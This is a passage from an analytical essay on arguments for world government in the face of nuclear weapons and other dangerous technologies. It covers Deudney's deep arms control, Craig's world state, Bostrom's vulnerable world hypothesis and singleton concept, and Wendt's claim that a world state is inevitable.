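The early one-worlders wanted a world state. Hans Morgenthau, one of the realists who came to share this view, told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament would amount to creating a world government. Deudney keeps the one-worlders' diagnosis but replaces the world state with very deep arms control. In a passage that Craig quotes, he imagines a regime on which all states, "even the most capable", depend for their security. States would no longer be in anarchy, because none could safely do without the regime, but nothing would command them as a government commands its citizens.

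In *Bounding Power*, Deudney adds an idea he calls recessed deterrence, which draws on the writer Jonathan Schell. States would give up their bombs but keep the ability to build them again. The knowledge that others could rearm would then deter attacks, much as arsenals do now. Reilly criticizes a related idea, also Schell's, that guerrilla war and passive resistance have made countries unconquerable. He observes that such countries would also be impossible to govern.

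Richard Falk argues instead that the world will never reach nuclear disarmament as long as governments treat arms control and nonproliferation as the basis of stability. The treaties so far fit his account, since most made arsenals smaller or more predictable but left them in place. Deudney wants arms control to continue until the weapons are gone, but if each step makes deterrence feel safer, it may also make the next step seem less urgent. Craig says that institutions constrain the nuclear states no more now than they did sixty years earlier.

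### How much do the near misses prove?

Deudney's case is urgent only if deterrence is likely to fail, and the best evidence that it is likely to fail is the number of times it nearly did. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the superpowers came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 over an issue that didn't affect the basic security of either. On the worst day of the crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to use the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it, though the witnesses disagree.

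Other cases came from faulty machines or mistakes. In November 1979 a training programme running on the American warning system made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a full attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false. In 1995, after the Cold War, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and President Yeltsin's aides opened his nuclear briefcase. There were also accidents with the bombs themselves. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a weapons-safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

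How much these incidents prove depends on how close they came to nuclear war. Suppose there were five serious ones. If each had a one in twenty chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all five was about 77 per cent, and our survival is unsurprising. If each had a one in three chance, it was about 13 per cent, and we were lucky. Nobody knows the real figures. A believer in deterrence can say that in every case somebody checked, hesitated and got it right, which is what fear of nuclear war is supposed to make people do. That is a reasonable reading of 1979, when other sensors soon showed that nothing was coming, but less so of 1983, when so much depended on who was on duty.

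The near misses also support a smaller remedy than Deudney's. False alarms are dangerous mainly because missiles are ready to launch within minutes. Governments could take the missiles off alert, or store the warheads separately, without giving up any sovereignty. The Cuban crisis is better evidence for Deudney, because the danger came from a dispute between two leaders who had no one above them to settle it.

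Some of the dangers have grown since the Cold War. In *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century*, Beardsworth, Behr and Luke (2019) mention the arsenals of Pakistan and North Korea, armed groups' interest in nuclear material, and new weapons that could undermine mutual deterrence. But they also mention that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine scrapped the Soviet nuclear systems left on their territory.

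### Craig's case for a world state

Craig and Deudney debated this in 2019, in the same special issue of a journal. Craig agrees with Deudney that nuclear weapons and anarchy cannot safely coexist, but thinks only a world state can solve the problem. That state could be weak in most respects, as long as it took every nuclear weapon from existing states and could stop anyone from building more. He has two main objections to Deudney's alternative.

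The first objection is about who would run the union. Craig notes that Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry have called for a liberal world order led by the United States. Russia and China would see this as an American empire under another name, just as Stalin saw the American plan for atomic control in 1946. They would stay out and keep their weapons. The liberal states would then have to stay armed against them, under tight central control, and the result would be much like the present. Deudney could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but Craig thinks waiting fits badly with Deudney's claim that the danger is urgent. Alternatively, the United States could build a nuclear lead large enough to force them in, but that would be very dangerous and the opposite of negarchy.

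Craig's objection is a good argument against the policy paper with Ikenberry but a weaker one against the theory. States can restrain each other's weapons without being liberal at home. The American union limited its members' armies even though some of them were brutally illiberal towards a large part of their population. The objection also applies to Craig's own proposal. If Moscow and Beijing would refuse to join an arms control regime for fear that Americans would dominate it, they have more reason to refuse a world state that holds all the nuclear weapons. Craig recognizes this and says the great powers would have to compromise on a government that none of them dominated. But if they could do that, they could presumably also agree on the kind of regime Deudney wants, which would require them to give up less.

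Craig's second objection is harder to answer. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and even a few can be decisive, so each state would want near certainty that the others had disarmed. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough. Craig argues that any regime able to provide more would need such strong powers of search and enforcement that it would itself be a state.

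### A member that decides to rearm

Suppose that every country has disarmed, and one then reveals that it has hidden a dozen bombs. In Craig's world state, the central government still has an arsenal and can threaten the cheat at once. In Deudney's union, the other members start rebuilding their own arsenals, which takes weeks or months. If the factories and the skilled people are spread over many countries, a dozen bombs can't destroy them all, and the cheat gains a short advantage but then faces a hostile coalition. A sensible government might therefore decide not to cheat.

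Mutual binding could remove the advantage of rearming but couldn't make rearming impossible, and a government that was desperate or expected to win quickly might try it. The likely result would be something like today, with several nuclear states watching each other. That is bad but survivable, so Deudney's union may be good enough for the atomic bomb. But if the first working example of a technology could do the damage, rebuilding the deterrent afterwards wouldn't help.

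Craig's world state would respond faster than Deudney's union, but it is less secure than he suggests. It could have a legal monopoly on weapons and still not know where the illegal ones are. Like the union, it would depend on inspectors finding a secret weapons workshop in time, and a province with a dozen hidden bombs could deter it much as North Korea now deters the United States. The world state's real advantage is its standing arsenal, but people also fear it because of that arsenal.

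In 1861 the American union faced members determined to rearm, and it stopped them even though it had almost no army when the war began. Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen from the states. The loyal states sent them, but four more states seceded rather than obey. The union won after four years because the states that stayed had most of the people and industry. It came out of the war looking more like a state, with constitutional amendments that gave the central government new authority over the members.

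That victory would be difficult to repeat, for two reasons. The Confederates had no weapons that could destroy New York in an afternoon. They were also the smaller side, since the seceding states had less than a third of the country's population, whereas the United States alone accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending in 2024. Twenty members of similar size could outweigh any one of them, but they may not be able to outweigh a superpower that rearms.

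### Would the institutions work without the culture?

Reilly thinks Deudney's most serious mistake concerns the people needed to run even a well-designed union. Deudney holds that procedures keep modern republics sound, so they no longer depend on the virtue of their citizens. He follows Immanuel Kant, who wrote that even a nation of devils could maintain a republic if they were intelligent enough. Reilly answers that checks and balances depend on officials having a good deal of honesty and public spirit, and that "the world is full of failed states with splendid constitutions". He adds that a republican government is ultimately restrained by a people able to hold it to account, and that hardly anything like this exists above the national level.

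Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, complains that the book treats republican ideas as a Western inheritance and plays down their presence in the political history of many other countries. If he is right, this partly helps Deudney, because the basis for a shared political culture is more widespread than Reilly assumes. But that basis is still far from a world public that could vote a government out. Nuclear states are also attached to their own image. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that states' need to preserve a stable identity hinders common security, but thinks they could change that identity from within.

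A nuclear union might need less shared culture than a national republic does. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, although neither trusted the other and their political systems had little in common. The procedures worked because each side could check the results itself. But the treaty covered one class of missile, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons in case it failed. When the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, it could still rely on those weapons, whereas the members of Deudney's union would have only the ability to make new ones.

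## How does Bostrom argue from dangerous inventions to global governance?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions that nobody has made yet, including some that one person might be able to use alone, whereas Deudney and Craig disagree about how to control a weapon that already exists and that only states have ever built. Bostrom argues that the world can have no general protection against these future inventions without much stronger policing within countries and much stronger global governance.

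Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. The closest historical example is European ocean-going ships, which were invented elsewhere but were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

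### Easy nukes

In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the government would have to close university departments without explanation, and the dismissed physicists would have plenty of time to guess the reason. Scientists abroad would also make the same discovery.

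In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments might try to confiscate the bomb materials after a few cities had been destroyed. They could ban glass and seize batteries, but enforcing the ban would require informers, constant raids on homes and very harsh punishments. In his pessimistic scenario, order breaks down and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The case is less fanciful than it sounds. The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that a one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 of wholesale electricity. He also recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor described a crude bomb made from a dozen kilos of plutonium oxide, high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. So the main protection cities have against home-made nuclear bombs is that plutonium is hard to get,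 and nobody knew in 1933 that it would be.

### What the hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is the present world order, which Bostrom describes by three features:

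1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
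3. Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom's term covers both the anarchy between states and states' imperfect control over individuals. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders, and this failure would matter far more if a murderer could destroy a city.

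Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is now over 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes. He thinks people who value living in a sovereign state could reasonably prefer a world government to something like a nuclear holocaust.

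### Four types of vulnerability

In a *type-1* vulnerability, such as easy nukes, destruction becomes too easy. For Bostrom, how easy is too easy depends on how much harm the weapon can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

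Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That would be over 8,000 people today, while the world had only about 550 cities with more than a million people in 2018. The attackers would not need to know each other or coordinate.

In a *type-2a* vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation. Each side would then have had reason to attack out of fear that the other would. In a note, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the American Pacific Fleet who claimed that for a time the Americans could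 locate every Soviet submarine.

In a *type-2b* vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that emissions from ordinary life would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

A *type-0* vulnerability is a hidden danger that strikes the first people to use a technology, although they meant no harm and took reasonable care. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. As a clear-cut example of a type-0 vulnerability, Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly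 turns the Earth into "strange matter".

Bostrom reserves type 0 for cases of bad luck. Suppose the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts this as type 2a, because competition would have pushed them into a risk they would otherwise have avoided. In a note, he gives a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible real example of type 2a.

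The remedies differ by type:

| Type | Example | Preventive policing | Global governance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: destruction is easy | Easy nukes | Needed | Needed if a state will not police its own people | When one lax state could endanger everybody |
| 2a: a few powerful actors gain from destruction | Safe first strike | Little direct help, and could make things worse | Needed | Not normally |
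| 2b: many people each do slight damage | Worse global warming | Needed only if the damage is hard to observe | Needed if some states leave the effort to others | When the damage is hard to observe and some states shirk |
| 0: the danger is hidden | Strange matter | No help | No help until somebody suspects the danger | No |

Einstein and Russell had to worry only about the safe first strike and similar dangers, and Bostrom reaches much the same conclusion about these as they did. He adds the argument from easy nukes, in which global governance is needed because a state might fail to control its own citizens. If one release of a germ could kill billions, he writes, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the means to stop its citizens from misusing the germ. He compares a country that refused to set up such controls because its constitution protected privacy to a failed state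 that shelters terrorists, but thinks the country would put the rest of the world in far greater danger.

### Why not give up the technology, or change people's motives?

A general halt to technology would avoid all four types. Bostrom counts ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a general halt would end almost all inventive activity. He considers that unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

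He is much more willing to give up particular lines of research. For example, he would discourage laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium in smaller plants with less energy, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. More generally, he wants people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time to find a defence, but it is not a permanent solution if nobody ever finds one.

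A selective halt also needs someone to enforce it. If several governments want cheap enriched uranium, persuading all of them to forgo laser enrichment is a type-2a problem. So for a technology that states want, relinquishment is one of the things governance would have to achieve, rather than a real alternative to it.

Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce it by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It would take about 1,200 if each could kill a million people, but only two if each could kill a billion. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required lies between half the old total and the old total. That interval spans a factor of two, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If every order of magnitude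 in the range is equally likely, the chance that the required number falls in that interval is about a tenth for a range of three orders of magnitude and a twentieth for a range of six.

Motives matter more when only a few governments have the dangerous capability. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For damage done by the general public, Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a small share of their income but ruins civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent, the change would help only if the actual saving lay between those two figures.

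### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very effective policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names until they are needed for an investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how such a system could be used.

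Bostrom says that if the cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to $1.08 trillion. This was about 1.2 per cent of that year's output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), but less than 1 per cent of output adjusted for differences in local prices (more than $130 trillion). His claim is roughly correct on either measure, but the $140 is an assumption, not an estimate. Paying one officer $20,000 a year would use up the entire budget for 143 people, so software would have to do nearly all the watching.

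Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. Suppose 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city. A system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still lose 80 cities, and one that stopped 99.99 per cent would lose about one. Even the better system would have a 55 per cent chance of letting at least one attacker through, which would be disastrous if a single success could kill billions. So the Panopticon could protect well when devastation takes hundreds of successful attacks but poorly when it takes only one. And if the software wrongly flagged each person just once in ten years, officers would face more than two million false alarms every day.

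Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the same journal, argues that repression could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group of would-be destroyers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but tyranny plausibly embitters some of its victims. Still, the calculation that shows little benefit from halving the number of would-be destroyers also shows little harm from doubling it. The objection is therefore minor if the Panopticon works, but more serious if it represses people without catching the attackers.

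Nielsen hopes for something less grim, and wonders whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the American National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know about them. He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there is room for improvement. But he offers no design, and every country would have to adopt even a good one.

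### Why the institutions might have to come first

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to set up the necessary surveillance or international body if they waited until a black ball appeared. States need years to agree that a problem exists, negotiate terms and build an organisation, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. A worldwide surveillance system would also take many years to build. But a laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how to use it to kill millions of people.

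His main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a danger, and disarming could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, but after decades of effort they had disarmed only partly. The repair of the ozone layer is his more encouraging case. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Thirteen years was fast enough for a slow-moving problem with affordable substitutes, but it would be far too slow if the recipe for a dangerous invention were already on the internet.

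Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to consent before anyone could use it. He also suggests that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

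The timing argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is awkward for his conclusion because it implies that the world needs global governance most when governments have the least reason to accept it. The earlier people build these institutions, the less they know about the danger, so they could prepare for germs and face a different threat. They would also be asking states to give up power because of an invention that might not exist, when the Soviet Union refused to do so even after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

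### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The chance that it is true is one reason to want better policing and governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not say whether it outweighs the drawbacks. He lists some of these, including the danger that a captured world government might never allow any alternative, but says that a full assessment is beyond the paper. He therefore stops short of recommending the Panopticon, although some critics treat it as his recommendation.

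He also asks for less than a general world government. The institutions need only be able to solve coordination problems where failure would devastate civilisation, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction. The police need only be able to stop acts that nearly everybody condemns. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as better oversight of biology laboratories and background checks on the people who work in them.

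The global governance Bostrom asks for could nevertheless come about in alarming ways. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could lead to global governance. If AI caused explosive growth, one country or coalition might become far stronger than the rest of the world combined and in effect govern it. Alternatively, the major powers might agree to stronger global governance to manage the growth. The resulting system of government could last an extremely long time, because it would have no rivals and AI could help preserve it.

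A dominant superpower would have the defect of any hegemon, since nobody could make it give up the black ball itself.

### Is there a black ball in the urn?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance but not for new costs, on the grounds that the costs are already well known. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has seen no data series showing such a trend. Hanson quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons per dollar and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

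This is a good answer to people who say that the world is already sliding towards easy nukes, but a weaker one to the hypothesis, which requires only one sudden jump. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war, and extrapolating from earlier explosives would not have predicted it. Nielsen notes that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

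Hanson also warns that extreme cases are a poor basis for law, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more governance might prevent against one that it might cause. Bostrom could reply that he doesn't claim to have weighed them, but then a government couldn't tell from his paper whether it should act.

Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the ordinary way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the world is vulnerable, but not that the catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and thinks many scientists take this for granted. He also notes that the danger of an invention depends on what else exists. For example, fire is much less dangerous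 in a city that has fire engines and building codes.

Some critics conclude from this that faster and broader progress is the best protection, because it would deliver the antidotes sooner. A cheap vaccine, for example, could turn a black ball grey. But suppose every dangerous invention has one antidote, and the two are equally likely to come first. With ten such inventions, the chance that the antidote comes first every time is one in 1,024. Faster progress helps if people have some time to find the antidote after the danger appears, but not if the first attack comes within days.

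Ćirković would rather find out in advance which balls are black. He proposes mapping the possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that people can steer research away from the dangerous ones. He is right that the urn exaggerates our ignorance, since engineers can often see roughly where a line of work is heading. Bostrom concedes this when he suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. But a good map of the dangerous technologies would also guide anyone who wanted to develop one, and somebody would still have to stop states from using the map that way.

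### An institution or a name for success?

Bostrom defines the missing capacity for global governance as the ability to "reliably solve the most serious global commons problems" and to secure cooperation between states even when they have very strong incentives to cheat. This definition specifies a result but not who would achieve it or how. The claim that preventing a safe first strike requires effective global governance is therefore true almost by definition. If two superpowers kept a ban because each could catch and punish the other's cheating, they would have effective global governance even with no authority above them.

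The same difficulty affects Bostrom's remark that, with effective global governance, the solution to the safe first strike "becomes trivial", because one can simply prohibit states from using the technology destructively. Getting a great power to obey such a prohibition is much harder than writing it, and by calling the governance "effective", Bostrom assumes that somebody has already managed this.

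In other passages Bostrom has in mind a specific kind of institution, one that could "compel every state to do its part" and might keep nuclear weapons of its own in case a state tried to rebuild an arsenal. Einstein wanted something similar in 1945. To show that the world needs such an institution, Bostrom would have to show that no arrangement among equals could be reliable enough. The Cold War and the long history of war show only that the arrangements tried so far have failed or fallen short.

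The definition is still useful as a standard for judging whether an arrangement would hold when the gains from cheating are very large, and whether it could be ready in time. Treaties and concerts of great powers may well fail that test, but a world government could fail it too, just as many national governments continue fossil fuel subsidies that they have the power to end.

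## What is a singleton, and will the world become one anyway?

Bostrom introduced another very broad term, "singleton", long before he wrote about the urn of inventions. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that the single agency at the top has two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

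An agency with these powers cannot have an independent rival within reach. For example, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were self-governing colonies on Mars. But many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. The machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. A singleton might even have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values and everybody who held them as one agency.

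The most relevant example is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom says that such a code would be a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour.

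### Is the claim true by definition?

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races. The example of the moral code comes close to implying that anything able to solve these problems is a singleton, but he doesn't say this.

If anything that solves such problems does count, then "stopping a dangerous technology requires a singleton" is true almost by definition, just as Bostrom's claim about effective global governance was. Whatever got every state to give up the technology would be a singleton. Even the Montreal Protocol would qualify, at least for the gases that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those gases with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually did, without a world government over them. A person could therefore accept the claim in this sense and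 still think that no world government is needed.

The claim is much more substantial if a singleton has to be a single agency that gives orders and has both of Bostrom's powers. The Montreal Protocol is then far from being one, since it can't tax anyone or redraw a border. Deudney's union would not be one either, because he wants no agency in it to be strong enough to overcome all the members. Anyone defending this version of the claim has to show that neither a treaty nor such a union could ever stop the technology, and explain why stopping one technology takes an agency that also controls taxes and territory.

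The five-premise argument depends on this second sense, because its fourth premise is about a power superior to every state. A moral code that everyone follows out of self-interest is not such a power. So defending the claim in the broad sense, which is easy, does not show that somebody has to build a world government.

### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also proposes the *singleton hypothesis*, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he considers it "more likely true than not".

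His first reason is that people have organised themselves on a larger and larger scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances, and this trend ends in a singleton if it continues. He also expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence to make a singleton easier to form, though he notes that cryptography could make a centralised one harder to form. One group might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Finally, people might come to support a singleton because they needed one to solve their common problems, especially after a catastrophe, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

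The hypothesis is easier to accept than it sounds, because it has no deadline and defines a singleton broadly. Someone who expects all cultures to converge on the same values could believe it without expecting a world government.

Bostrom adds that a singleton might last for ever, if surveillance and mind control let it prevent any internal challenge. This could be the best argument for the hypothesis. If a singleton would never end once formed, even a tiny yearly chance of one forming makes it almost certain that one eventually will. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that a singleton forms is about 1 per cent within ten years, but over 99 per cent within five thousand.

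This calculation could be wrong for two reasons. First, large empires have so far tended to break up, so a permanent singleton would need security technologies that no emperor had. Second, human extinction is also permanent and could happen before a singleton forms. If both had the same yearly chance, each would be equally likely to come first.

### Wendt's five stages

*Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) makes the bolder claim that a world state, a much narrower outcome, is bound to come. It might not look much like today's states. Countries could keep their own armies and most of their local politics, as long as a common authority made binding decisions about the use of force. Wendt thinks the European Union, if completed and extended to the whole world, would qualify.

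Wendt starts from Deudney's argument that missiles and nuclear weapons have made states as easy to kill as individuals. Deudney treats this technology as coming from outside politics, but Wendt thinks anarchy itself produces it, because states that distrust each other compete for better weapons. He therefore concludes that war will keep getting more destructive as long as anarchy lasts.

But Wendt doesn't think fear is enough to create a world state, and he gives two reasons, both from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. First, a government that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation to destroy it, so states can deter each other and are less desperate than Hobbes's individuals. Second, Hobbes explained why people should obey a government that already exists. Before there is one, people who don't trust each other have nobody to enforce the agreement that would create it.

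Wendt therefore adds a second cause, the desire for recognition. By his definition, recognising someone means accepting them as an independent person with rights, whom others may not kill or use as they please. He takes from Hegel the idea that unequal recognition cannot last, because people who are denied it will struggle for it, and even a master gets little satisfaction from the respect of a slave he considers worthless. States want recognition too, because in a war people die simply for belonging to an enemy state.

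These two causes push the world through five stages:

1. In a *system of states*, each state treats the others as enemies without rights. Either the strong conquer the weak, or equals wear each other out and agree to recognise each other, as Wendt thinks they did in the Peace of Westphalia of 1648.
2. In a *society of states*, governments accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. Better weapons make these wars more costly, and citizens see less reason to die in them.
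3. In a *world society*, states settle their disputes peacefully. But they have no duty to defend each other if a revolution somewhere produces an aggressive government.
4. Under *collective security*, all members defend any member that comes under attack. They do so voluntarily, however, and a state can still leave and rearm.
5. In a *world state*, a common authority can enforce everyone's recognition of everyone else, and states lose the right to go to war on their own.

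Wendt accepts that the world can slide back, as it did in the Second World War, but he thinks every stage before the last is too unstable to be permanent. For example, he thinks that if the Axis had conquered the world, the conquered peoples would either have broken away or won equal recognition inside a world state. In January 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, but said his argument did not depend on the date.

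Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in his argument. He defends it partly by saying that unenforceable recognition isn't really recognition, because it depends on the other side's goodwill. This standard seems too demanding. Norway and Sweden have lived side by side since 1905 with no higher authority that could stop one from invading the other, and neither appears to feel unrecognised. An enforceable guarantee might make them slightly safer, but that doesn't mean they will struggle until they get one.

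His other reason concerns the great powers, which have the most to lose. Wendt expects small states and armed groups, such as his examples of North Korea and al-Qaeda, to acquire more destructive weapons until the great powers would rather submit to binding law than face the growing threat. North Korea tested its first atomic bomb three years later, and the United States responded with sanctions and missile defences, without giving up any sovereignty. One case over two decades can't refute a theory about the long run, but it shows that a great power can respond to a new threat by protecting itself. Wendt needs a reason why that would eventually stop working.

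### Could people simply refuse?

Wendt became known for constructivism, the view that people create the identities and interests of states and can change them. His best-known slogan was that anarchy is what states make of it. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable contradicts this view. He writes that death is beyond the power of human free will, but very little else is. If anarchy depends on what states do, they could presumably maintain it indefinitely.

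Wendt had tried to answer this in advance by saying that people choose the route and the speed. In his 2005 reply to Shannon, he argued that people's choices start the process, but its long-term direction goes beyond what any of them intends. This is coherent, since drivers' choices can produce traffic jams that none of them wants. But each driver is one of thousands, whereas the governments of three or four great powers could see a world state coming and decide to stay out. Wendt hasn't shown that they couldn't keep refusing, which his last step requires.

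In 2025 a critic who draws on the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott raised a related objection, asking why anyone would stay committed to such a risky project indefinitely. The critic examined efforts to reform the United Nations Security Council between 2012 and 2022 and found its members stuck between two opposed attitudes. In the critic's view, proposals for global reform will always provoke resistance, so the struggle need not end in a shared identity. Ten years of deadlock are weak evidence against a theory that allows for long setbacks, but the theory is hard to test if it sets no limit on how long they can last.

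E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* raises another objection to the prediction. Its example is the QWERTY keyboard, which manufacturers adopted to slow typists down so that typewriters wouldn't jam. People still use it because so many have already learned it. The layout's survival is easy to explain now, but nobody could have predicted it before the first machines were sold. Wendt relies on the same kind of self-reinforcing process, and the keyboard shows that accidents can affect where such a process ends. He could answer that accidents don't matter because many different routes lead to a world state, but he would need to show that they can't change the outcome for states as they did for keyboards.

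There is also a problem with what Wendt takes from Hegel. Lee argues in *Freedom, the State, and War* that Hegel expected states that had reconciled their own citizens to become more confrontational abroad, because people who find their freedom in a particular state have more reason to fight for it. The French Revolution fits this well. It turned subjects into citizens, and France then fought most of Europe for most of 23 years. Western Europe since 1945 fits Wendt better, since its states have treated their citizens more equally and stopped fighting each other. Recognition at home seems able to lead to either war or peace abroad, which makes it harder to argue that a world state is inevitable.

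### Extrapolating from the number of states

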